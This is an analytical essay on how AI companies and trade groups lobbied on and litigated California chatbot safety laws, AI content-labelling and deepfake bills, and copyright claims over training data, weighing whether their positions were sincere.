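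SB 243's $1,000 minimum for damages is probably less dangerous to companies than it looks. A claimant must have suffered an injury because of the violation, and most teenagers who missed a break reminder would struggle to show one. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, warned of lawsuits over a software "glitch". If a glitch suppressed the reminder for 100,000 minors, the minimum damages would reach $100 million only if all of them could show such an injury.

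### Is an ordinary assistant a companion?

The trade groups' main objection to SB 243 was that it defined "companion chatbot" too broadly. TechNet wrote for a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In its letter, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), TechNet complained that "general purpose AI models are still included in this definition" and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview would be meeting a user's social needs.

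SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, it probably covers a general assistant with its memory switched on, even if a 16-year-old uses it only for chemistry homework. The assistant converses naturally and adapts to her, and if she wrote about a break-up, it would respond warmly and remember it the next day. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations probably falls outside the law.

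*Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis (Eichen and Leong, 2026), likewise concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The trade groups were right about the bill's scope, but that does not make the scope a defect. The committee's staff replied that people form intense attachments to general assistants too, and that including them was essential. Raine's death, the best-known Californian case, supports the staff's view because he was using ChatGPT, which a definition limited to products sold as companions would have left out.

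The complaint of vagueness is stronger. The staff explained "social needs" by referring to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but a court would not have to adopt a psychologist's scheme that is not in the statute.

The objection to the broad definition was a much better argument against AB 1064 than against SB 243, because the bills attached different duties to it. SB 243 requires a homework assistant to have a crisis protocol, and the staff noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already directed users to crisis services. AB 1064's similarly broad definition could have forced the same assistant to shut out everyone under 18.

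### How one bill shrank and the other failed

In July 2025, SB 243 still required regular independent audits, a reminder at the start of every conversation, and steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. By September, legislators had removed these provisions. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that they had also exempted some video games and smart speakers. The Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support. According to *California's next AI chatbots fight* (Axios, 2025), critics also objected that a company's duties to minors began only when it knew a user's age, which made it easier for companies to claim ignorance.

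The industry group CCIA, by contrast, went from opposing SB 243 to supporting it, according to CalMatters (2025). The head of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, called the bill "practical, targeted, and workable". Both groups continued to oppose AB 1064.

CCIA's change of position is some evidence for the merits defence, because the bill it came to support still let injured people sue. But the audit requirement had been removed by then, and the alternative to SB 243 was a much more expensive bill. An association that wanted only to limit costs would also have backed SB 243, in the hope that the governor would sign it instead. TechNet still had concerns about SB 243. This was at least consistent, since the final text still covered general assistants and let people sue, both of which TechNet had criticised in July.

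The lobbying was substantial. Lima-Strong found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense Media. These sums exclude the busiest months and cover many bills, and the disclosures don't show how much of the lobbying concerned these two. TechNet also spent roughly $10,000 on advertisements against AB 1064, and warned in some of them that teachers would be unable to prepare students for the future.

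On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he said might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. Trade groups had argued much the same, but the bill's "foreseeably capable" standard gave him a good reason to believe it. In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised to work on a new bill the following year.

OpenAI praised the signing of SB 243 for "setting clear guardrails", Newsday reported, while Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger". OpenAI's praise is weak evidence of its policy because it came after the signing and the law required little of the company.

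### The attempt to strengthen SB 243

Padilla followed SB 243 with SB 300 in January 2026. SB 243 required operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. SB 300 would have dropped the "reasonable measures" qualifier, requiring operators to prevent such output, and would have covered a wider range of material.

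A coalition including TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the coalition objected to replacing "reasonableness-based standards" and said nobody had yet been able to observe how SB 243 worked in practice.

Both points had some merit. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a given kind of output, so an absolute duty would make even a careful company liable. SB 243 had also been in force for only twelve days when the committee met. However, TechNet was now defending standards from a law it had declined to support four months earlier. CCIA's position was more consistent with its past, since it had backed SB 243 as written. An Assembly committee approved SB 300 by 13 votes to 0 in August, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026).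 By then, legislators were working mostly on a broader bill.

### OpenAI's ballot measure

OpenAI had meanwhile proposed a ballot initiative that, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reused the language of SB 243. Padilla accused the industry of trying to "freeze" future regulation. The initiative could have made the existing law harder to strengthen, because the California legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved statute unless the statute allows it. If the initiative merely repeated that law, it would also have added little protection.

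Common Sense Media had a competing initiative. In October, in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, it had blamed the technology lobby for AB 1064's defeat. On 9 January 2026 it joined forces with OpenAI to support a single measure that Common Sense Media had drafted, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The act would require companies to estimate users' ages, prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance, give parents controls and stop targeting advertisements at children.

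The joint measure counts in OpenAI's favour on the substitute test, because it was binding, covered the same harm as AB 1064, and went well beyond SB 243. But OpenAI was facing a rival initiative that it might have lost to, so joining Common Sense Media was prudent whatever OpenAI thought of regulation.

In March a coalition of other advocates published an open letter against "OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Business groups also preferred legislation to a ballot measure. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) criticised ballot proposals that would have limited the legislature's role, though it opposed Padilla's new bill, SB 1119, unless he amended it. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put their measure on hold. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy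 Wicks built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which they later named Adam's Law after Raine.

### What Adam's Law requires

The legislature passed Adam's Law on 31 August 2026, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

An operator must determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. These risks include unlawful discrimination, so California has adopted a kind of assessment for children's chatbots that Colorado dropped for hiring software. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next, send push notifications,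 or talk to a child for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. The operator must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest and discouraging a child from confiding in an adult.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for actual damages.

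The law is still milder than the version before the Assembly in July. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes that earlier version. The right-hand column below follows the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | Bill in July 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | First by 2029, then usually every two years; the attorney general gets a summary, and the full report only for cause |
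| Smaller operators | Audits for all | No audits until 2032 for operators with revenue under $500 million |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages for any violation that harms a child | Actual damages only, and only for breaches of certain duties; emotional harm must amount to serious distress |
| Prosecutors' lawsuits | Civil penalties and punitive damages | The same civil penalties, with no provision for punitive damages |
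| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm, if accounts are linked | On an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, warn a linked parent or offer a direct route to a crisis line |
| Memory | Deletion within 48 hours unless a parent agrees otherwise | Off by default, with exceptions for safety and for saved chats from age 16 |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
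| Romance | No express ban | Reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest |

The families' right to sue was weakened the most. Adam's Law does not let them sue an operator for skipping its risk assessment or audit. It also repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, which were covered by the $1,000 minimum in damages. A child who sues over a missing reminder that she is talking to AI now has to prove her actual damages. The minimum still applies to violations of SB 243's crisis protocol.

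Some amendments did fix problems that industry groups had identified. TechNet had complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would require different reminders and define sexual material differently, and repealing the older duties removed both conflicts. The Chamber's coalition had wanted the legislature, rather than the attorney general, to define the audits, and the final text defines them. The coalition had also pointed out that the privacy clause banned every use of a child's data that the bill did not authorise, and that the bill authorised none. The final text allows uses necessary to provide the service or protect the user.

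These changes left most of the duties in place, which makes Adam's Law a better amendment test than anything in Colorado. But the legislature also removed punitive damages in the same round. If an association then dropped its opposition, it would be unclear whether the clearer drafting or the smaller liability had persuaded it.

### What the developers sought

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, worked with the bill's three authors, and the talks were sometimes heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", each with its own points. Forlini's source would not say which points were most contentious, and the aims of Google, Meta and Amazon are largely unknown.

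OpenAI's aims are clearer. It told legislators that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no endless feed and most teenagers use it for specific projects. It also wanted to keep ChatGPT's memory. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and lets students continue long projects. The final text is somewhat closer to this position, but it still turns memory off unless a parent turns it on.

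OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom is dated 28 August. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records amendments on the same day. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, says the amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman influenced the amendments. The letter lists seven groups of provisions that OpenAI supports. These include independent audits but not the families' right to sue.

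The timing suggests that the smaller liability mattered to OpenAI, though the company may simply have waited until the text was settled. It also had little prospect of stopping the bill, which the Senate had already passed unanimously, so it had more reason to negotiate than to oppose it.

Even so, OpenAI's support means more than its praise for SB 243 did. OpenAI already offered parental controls and a teenage version of ChatGPT, but the law restricts a feature that the company calls integral to that version. The law also exposes OpenAI to audits, large penalties and lawsuits over a harm that its product has allegedly already caused. A company that accepted binding duties only for future catastrophes would not have endorsed it. The endorsement could still reflect a wish to keep costs down, because OpenAI had helped to make the law less expensive to comply with.

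Forlini calls this an abrupt change of strategy. In 2025 OpenAI focused on stopping state AI laws. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote favourably about proposals for a federal moratorium on them, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed them. In 2026 OpenAI began helping to write such laws. O'Leary's phrase "in the absence of federal action" suggests the company had changed its view of what was achievable, but not necessarily its preference for national rules.

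### Anthropic's exemption

Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. The exemption is only partial. An operator that excludes children is exempt from the duties on memory, time limits and harmful conduct, but it must still determine each user's age, without relying on its terms of service, and publish a description of how it does so. If a device or app store has not supplied the user's age, another California law sets the standard for determining it. Eichen and Leong note that the draft regulations under that law reject both self-declaration and age limits in terms of service.

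The exemption is also open to any company that bans minors, as Character.AI announced it would in October 2025, so it is hard to criticise as a private favour. Companies that use it give up their teenage customers, and a child protection law is less needed where there are no children. The exemption's main weakness is the age check, because a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult would lose most of the protections.

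### What a member owes for its trade association

When AB 1064 failed, *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025) blamed OpenAI in its headline, but Bauer-Kahan's statement said that "the tech industry" had lobbied against the bill. TechNet had lobbied against it, and *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) noted that TechNet's members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. However, TechNet's campaign does not prove that each member wanted it.

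The channel test does show a gap between OpenAI's position and TechNet's. In 2025 TechNet called age verification "privacy intrusive and costly". In July 2026 it argued that outside audits impose substantial costs and do not necessarily produce better results than a company's own evaluations. It added that legislators had removed audits from SB 243 after "industry engagement". Eight weeks later OpenAI listed age checks and independent audits among the provisions it strongly supported.

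The gap between OpenAI's position and TechNet's may be smaller than it looks. TechNet criticised annual audits, and OpenAI endorsed audits every two years. TechNet also represents companies that, unlike OpenAI, had not already built age-prediction software. But if the gap is real, it benefited OpenAI, which could appear cooperative while its trade association pressed for a lighter law.

Attributing every TechNet letter to OpenAI or Anthropic would be unfair. Associations look for positions that most members can accept, and the most reluctant members often have the most influence over those positions. A company may also stay in an association for the association's work on tax or immigration. Still, members pay for the lobbying, benefit when it succeeds, and are free to disagree in public.

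It is reasonable to hold a member responsible for failing to dissent, which is a lesser charge than lobbying against the bill itself. The charge is more serious if the bill is central to the member's business, if the member sits on the association's board (a factor InfluenceMap also weighs for climate lobbying), or if the member has broken with the association over other bills. If a company has publicly contradicted its association to support a catastrophic-risk law, its silence on a chatbot bill looks more like a choice, because it has shown that it can dissent.

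By this standard, the charge of inconsistency is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. ChatGPT was the product in the Raine case, so OpenAI could not have overlooked the chatbot bills, while Anthropic did not allow minors to use its products. OpenAI's letter of 28 August largely rebuts the charge over Adam's Law, because it came before the final vote and contradicted TechNet on audits. OpenAI's praise for SB 243 does not rebut the charge for 2025, because by then TechNet's opposition could no longer affect the result.

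### What the companies told the courts

Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Both families relied mainly on product liability and negligence, which are part of the existing law that developers say covers present harms.

Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. It argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and that its service is not a product under product liability law. If the judge had accepted either argument, much of the case would have failed even if all the mother's allegations were true. The company was disputing whether existing law applies to chatbots at all, which undercuts the claim that existing law is enough.

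In May 2025 the judge rejected the First Amendment defence at that stage and let the case proceed on a product liability theory. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. In July 2026 the Assembly committee's staff wrote that courts were "just beginning to grapple" with whether the First Amendment protects AI output, and that companies were making similar arguments in other pending cases.

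The Florida case, however, provides little evidence about whether frontier developers are sincere. Character.AI is not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared. Google was also a defendant, and it has published a framework and argues that existing law suffices for most uses. But it said publicly that it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app. This is a dispute about who was responsible for the product, and existing law is well suited to settling it.

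In its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, OpenAI used both kinds of argument. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms of use that required parental consent for minors and prohibited use for self-harm. These are ordinary defences in a negligence or product liability case. In making them, OpenAI disputed its responsibility for this death without denying that a developer could be responsible for another.

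But OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for content provided by others. This is an ambitious reading of the statute, because ChatGPT writes its own replies. If courts accepted it, developers would be immune from many lawsuits over what their chatbots write, regardless of how carefully they had designed the chatbots. This defense therefore comes much closer to rejecting responsibility in principle.

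Even this pleading is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes the law should be. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to use it later, so lawyers usually include every arguable defence, even if some are inconsistent with others. Pleading Section 230 is evidence that a company rejects accountability only to the extent that companies that reject it are more likely to plead Section 230 in such a case than companies that accept it. The rates for the two groups are unknown, but they are probably close.

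A company's choices are more informative when no court deadline forces them. Under Adam's Law, the remedies add to those available under other laws, so the statute OpenAI endorsed leaves families free to bring claims like the Raines'. But a state law cannot override the federal immunity in Section 230, so OpenAI could support Adam's Law and still plead that immunity against a family that sues under it. OpenAI could also waive that defence, and because doing so would be costly, it would be strong evidence that the company accepts the liability it endorsed.

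## Laws on deepfakes and content labels

In August 2024, before it endorsed Adam's Law, OpenAI backed another present-harm bill, a California measure on labelling AI-made content. It opposed the catastrophic-risk bill SB 1047 the same month. Developers have also supported two federal bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). This support counts against the selective-responsibility charge, though an endorsement is weak evidence if the bill binds somebody else, costs the company nothing or will pass anyway.

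### AB 3211 before and after its amendments

Assemblymember Wicks's labelling bill, AB 3211, was strict at first. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the June 2024 version would have required developers to put a hard-to-remove watermark in everything their models produced, including text, keep a searchable database of potentially deceptive content, and report watermark failures to the state within 96 hours. Independent auditors would have checked an annual risk report. The maximum fine for each violation would have been $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater.

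The committee's list of supporters included no AI developers. TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, another technology trade group, opposed the bill. Their coalition said that no program could watermark text. This was slightly out of date, since Google had announced a text watermark in May, but the technology was immature. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that did not face fines under the bill, also thought it was too broad. BSA, a software trade association, called the bill "unworkable", partly because of its tight deadlines for reporting failures. Kobie's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe among BSA's members.

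Legislators then dropped the audits, the database, the 96-hour reports and the references to text from the bill. The final version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), still required developers to attach provenance data, a record of where content came from, to images, video and audio. It also required them to offer the public a tool for reading the data and to test how well the data resisted removal and forgery.

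The maximum fine fell to $100,000 for an intentional or grossly negligent violation and $25,000 for any other. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for one careless mistake fell from $100 million to $25,000. But the text did not define "violation". If each unlabelled image had counted as a separate violation, the fines for 10,000 images could still have reached $250 million.

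### OpenAI's letter and TechNet's

OpenAI supported the amended bill in a letter to Wicks from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, which Reuters reported on 26 August (Tong, 2024, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*). Microsoft and Adobe also supported it, according to CalMatters' *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. When OpenAI endorsed the bill, passage looked likely because the Assembly had passed it 62–0, but it still needed a Senate vote and the governor's signature. On 31 August, the last day of the session, a senator had it moved to the inactive file, and it died without a Senate vote.

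Three of BSA's members seem to pass the amendment test, since they switched to supporting the bill after legislators removed a defect that BSA had named and kept the labelling duty. But the same amendments greatly reduced the fines, which might also have won over a company that cared only about cost. OpenAI had already promised much of what the bill required. In July 2023 it and six other companies voluntarily committed to the White House to develop watermarks or similar labels, and by June 2024 it had announced that it would add C2PA metadata, a type of provenance data, to its images. Microsoft and Adobe had helped to found the coalition behind that standard, so they stood to gain from a law that pushed competitors towards it.

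TechNet and its allies wrote to oppose the amended bill on the day Reuters reported OpenAI's letter. Many of the objections in TechNet's *CA AB 3211 Senate Floor Letter Oppose* (2024) concerned duties on large online platforms and camera makers. OpenAI had no social network and made no cameras, so these duties would not have applied to it. Microsoft's support is harder to dismiss because the bill probably covered two of its services, LinkedIn and Bing.

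TechNet was right that platforms would have had to attach some data to every upload. Its argument that detection was too inaccurate applied better to the June version. Under the August version, platforms would only have had to read labels already in a file and mark everything else as having "unknown provenance", which does not require detecting fakes. TechNet also wanted a federal standard, but in its letter it did not mention the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal bill that two senators had already introduced.

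OpenAI had complained about a patchwork of state laws when it opposed SB 1047, but Reuters reported no such complaint in OpenAI's letter on AB 3211. The difference may be innocent, since a developer can put the same label on every image it makes, wherever the user lives. But CalMatters names OpenAI among the companies that lobbied that year against AB 2930, a bill requiring impact assessments for discriminatory AI, with fines of $25,000 per violation. In one session, OpenAI opposed demanding bills on catastrophes and discrimination, and supported a labelling bill that had become much less demanding. This fits cost avoidance better than it fits the selective-responsibility charge.

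Differences in drafting could also explain the pattern, though not everyone thought AB 3211 was better drafted than SB 1047. *RTFB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called SB 1047 "a carefully written bill" and contrasted it with AB 3211 and most other technology bills. But that criticism concerned an earlier version of AB 3211, and OpenAI endorsed the amended one.

### The labelling laws that passed

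California enacted a different labelling bill in 2024, SB 942, which put its main duties on AI developers. They must embed hidden labels in images, video and audio and provide a free detection tool. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the same trade groups in opposition and no developer in support. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a frontier developer.

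Wicks introduced another bill, AB 853, in 2025. It covers platforms, camera makers and websites that host AI models for download, and it postponed SB 942 from January to August 2026. AB 853 required almost nothing of OpenAI and gave it more time to comply with SB 942, yet the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) does not list OpenAI, Microsoft or Adobe among the bill's supporters. Such lists can miss late endorsements, as the June 2024 list missed OpenAI's. Still, there is no sign that OpenAI continued to support labelling laws after AB 3211 failed.

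TechNet (2025) thanked Wicks for the delay but urged senators to vote no, partly because industry standards were "still being developed". It had made a similar objection the year before. The objection was reasonable for an immature technology, but TechNet did not say how mature the technology would have to be, so the only amendment that could have met the objection was further delay. Governor Newsom signed AB 853, and SB 942's labelling duties took effect in August 2026.

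### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The act places duties on users and platforms, but none on developers that don't run a platform.

Some companies supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act early. After a Senate committee approved the bill in 2024, but before either chamber had voted, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act* included endorsements from Microsoft, Meta, IBM and TechNet, among others. TechNet's endorsement is consistent with its complaint about AB 3211, because the bill proposed a single national rule.

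Other support came when the bill was almost certain to pass. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025. In April, after the House majority leader had promised a vote, Google, Amazon and X joined Meta and TechNet in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in that letter, among the 124 names on the Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations*, or in the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Support Letter* (2025).

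The Act would have cost OpenAI and Anthropic little or nothing, while Meta, Google and Microsoft had to meet its deadline on their own platforms. Support therefore came from the companies that had to comply, rather than from those the Act barely affected. But the supporters' costs were modest. Meta had already helped to develop StopNCII.org, a service that helps victims stop intimate images from spreading online, and the Act did not require any company to change what its image generators could produce.

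In a comment on the blog post *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, a person who had lobbied on the Act wrote that advocates of the moratorium on state AI laws "wouldn't be so gauche as to oppose" the Act, but that at every step they avoided taking a position or helping behind the scenes. The commenter thought this was bad strategy, since supporting a popular measure would have eased the pressure to regulate AI.

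The account is plausible, but it comes from one person and names no companies. It cannot describe the whole industry, because several of the largest companies signed public letters. It might describe OpenAI, whose policy chief wrote favourably about a moratorium, but OpenAI's absence from the lists could also mean nobody asked it to sign.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal property right in AI-generated copies of their voice and likeness. The 2025 bill would make individuals and companies liable for producing unauthorised copies and require platforms to remove copies when notified, according to *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Klobuchar's office. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2025) says that those who distribute copies would also be liable, as would platforms that host a copy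 they know to be unauthorised.

A developer's liability depends largely on whether it "produces" the copy when a user asks its model to imitate an actor. The 2025 bill covered software makers only if they designed or marketed their software mainly for copying particular people without permission. This would exempt most general-purpose models, though a developer that distributed the copies could still be liable.

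OpenAI and YouTube, which Google owns, announced their support for the NO FAKES Act in April 2025, and IBM also endorsed it. The recording industry's list of supporters included Adobe, but IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators* (2025) later reported that this was an error. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) notes that neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version passed, and sponsors introduced another in May 2026, again with support from OpenAI, YouTube and IBM.

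Early support for a bill is better evidence than late support, since endorsing a bill that is certain to pass costs a company nothing. But endorsing an unlikely bill can also cost little. If a law would cost a company $10 million and its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 10% to 12%, the endorsement has an expected cost of $200,000.

The bill would also largely override state laws on digital copies. Companies that complain about a patchwork would gain a single national standard in return for accepting new federal liability. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that the industry has mostly refused such trades. OpenAI's and YouTube's support for NO FAKES is an exception. The merits defence predicts this support, although YouTube gave up more than OpenAI because it runs a platform that would have to remove the copies.

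### Grok's sexualised images

X signed the April 2025 letters supporting the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By the end of that year, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in late December.

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, at first put the responsibility on users. In a post quoted in Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI limited image generation in the second week of January. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that on 14 January the company announced it had blocked the Grok account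 on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The news site NOTUS cited several reports that users could easily get round the restrictions.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have stopped Grok from making these images. Its requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours did not take effect until May 2026, and it applies only after a victim complains. At its peak rate, Grok could have made more than 320,000 images in the 48 hours X would have had to remove the first one. The Act may also not have covered many of the images, because Grok usually blocked nudity and put people in bikinis instead.

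Lawmakers responded quickly, though mostly with measures against users and platforms. On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible for creating sexual deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). Representative Jake Auchincloss promoted a bill on hosting such images, according to Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026). Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

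Some members of Congress blamed the developer. eWeek reported in *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk Over Grok's Sexualized AI Deepfakes* (2026) that three senior House Democrats accused xAI in February of refusing to stop the images. In April, Senator Ossoff's office called X and xAI "complicit" in the harm in its *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026), for letting people make the images and for carrying advertisements for other undressing apps.

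### Do developers back only duties that fall on others?

| Measure | Who must act | Burden on a general-purpose developer without a platform | Developers on record in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3211 (died in 2024) | Developers, large platforms, camera makers | Labels, a detection tool and tests | OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe |
| SB 942 (passed in 2024) | Developers of widely used systems | Labels and a detection tool | None on the committee's list |
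| AB 853 (passed in 2025) | Platforms, camera makers, model-hosting sites | None, and more time to comply with SB 942 | None on the Senate's list |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (passed in 2025) | People who publish intimate images; platforms | None | Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, IBM, Adobe |
| NO FAKES Act (reintroduced in 2026) | People and companies that make or distribute copies; platforms | Small, unless it distributes copies itself | OpenAI, Google's YouTube, IBM |

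Companies seem to back duties they already largely meet. OpenAI was adding provenance data to its images before it endorsed AB 3211, and Meta had worked on removing intimate images before it endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove them. The idea that developers back only duties that fall on others fits less well, because OpenAI would then have supported AB 853 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Meta would have opposed the latter.

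This doesn't show whether they acted on principle, because a company that sincerely believed in labels would also add them first and then want its competitors to do the same. OpenAI's endorsement of Adam's Law remains the better evidence.

None of these five measures would clearly make the developer of a general-purpose model pay a victim for what the model produced. The harm done with Grok shows how large that gap can be. A bill that let victims sue the company whose image generator digitally undressed them would be a much harder test of developers' support for laws on present harms. Even a developer with good safeguards would face claims when those safeguards failed, so the bill it endorsed would cost it money.

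## Copyright claims over training data

Copyright law requires much more of companies that train general-purpose models than the laws on labels and deepfakes did. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Other developers face similar lawsuits and reply that training on copyrighted work is lawful, and that no court had ruled otherwise when they began. On this view, a company that resists an untested legal theory is not evading a known duty.

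### Why the question was open

Copying a whole book without permission normally infringes copyright. Fair use is an exception in American law, and courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies:

1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original
2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a collection of facts
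3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

There is no formula for combining them, though the first and fourth usually matter most.

AI developers had a respectable legal precedent for copying books. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable, because a search tool does not replace the books. AI developers also copy whole books for a new purpose. But Google's tool helped readers find the books, whereas a language model produces text that may compete with them.

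The first American ruling on fair use and AI training data came in February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. By then OpenAI had been training large models for years. The ruling concerned Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search tool. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that Judge Stephanos Bibas had sent the fair use question to a jury in 2023, then postponed the trial and reversed himself on nearly every issue. Developers could reasonably call the question open when an experienced judge had changed his mind this much.

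Developers knew they usually had a duty to get permission before copying books. They were betting that fair use, a defence the defendant has to prove, would cover them. The bet was reasonable, but a company that makes it should expect to pay if it loses. It also needs a plausible argument for each thing it did, including how it obtained the books.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in California in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had replaced its own paper copies with digital ones. But he ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use, even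 if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

Alsup did not decide whether Claude could lawfully reproduce a book for its users, because the authors had not alleged that it did. In July he let the case proceed as a class action over the pirated copies. Anthropic, supported by the trade groups CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association, asked an appeals court to review that decision but settled before the court ruled.

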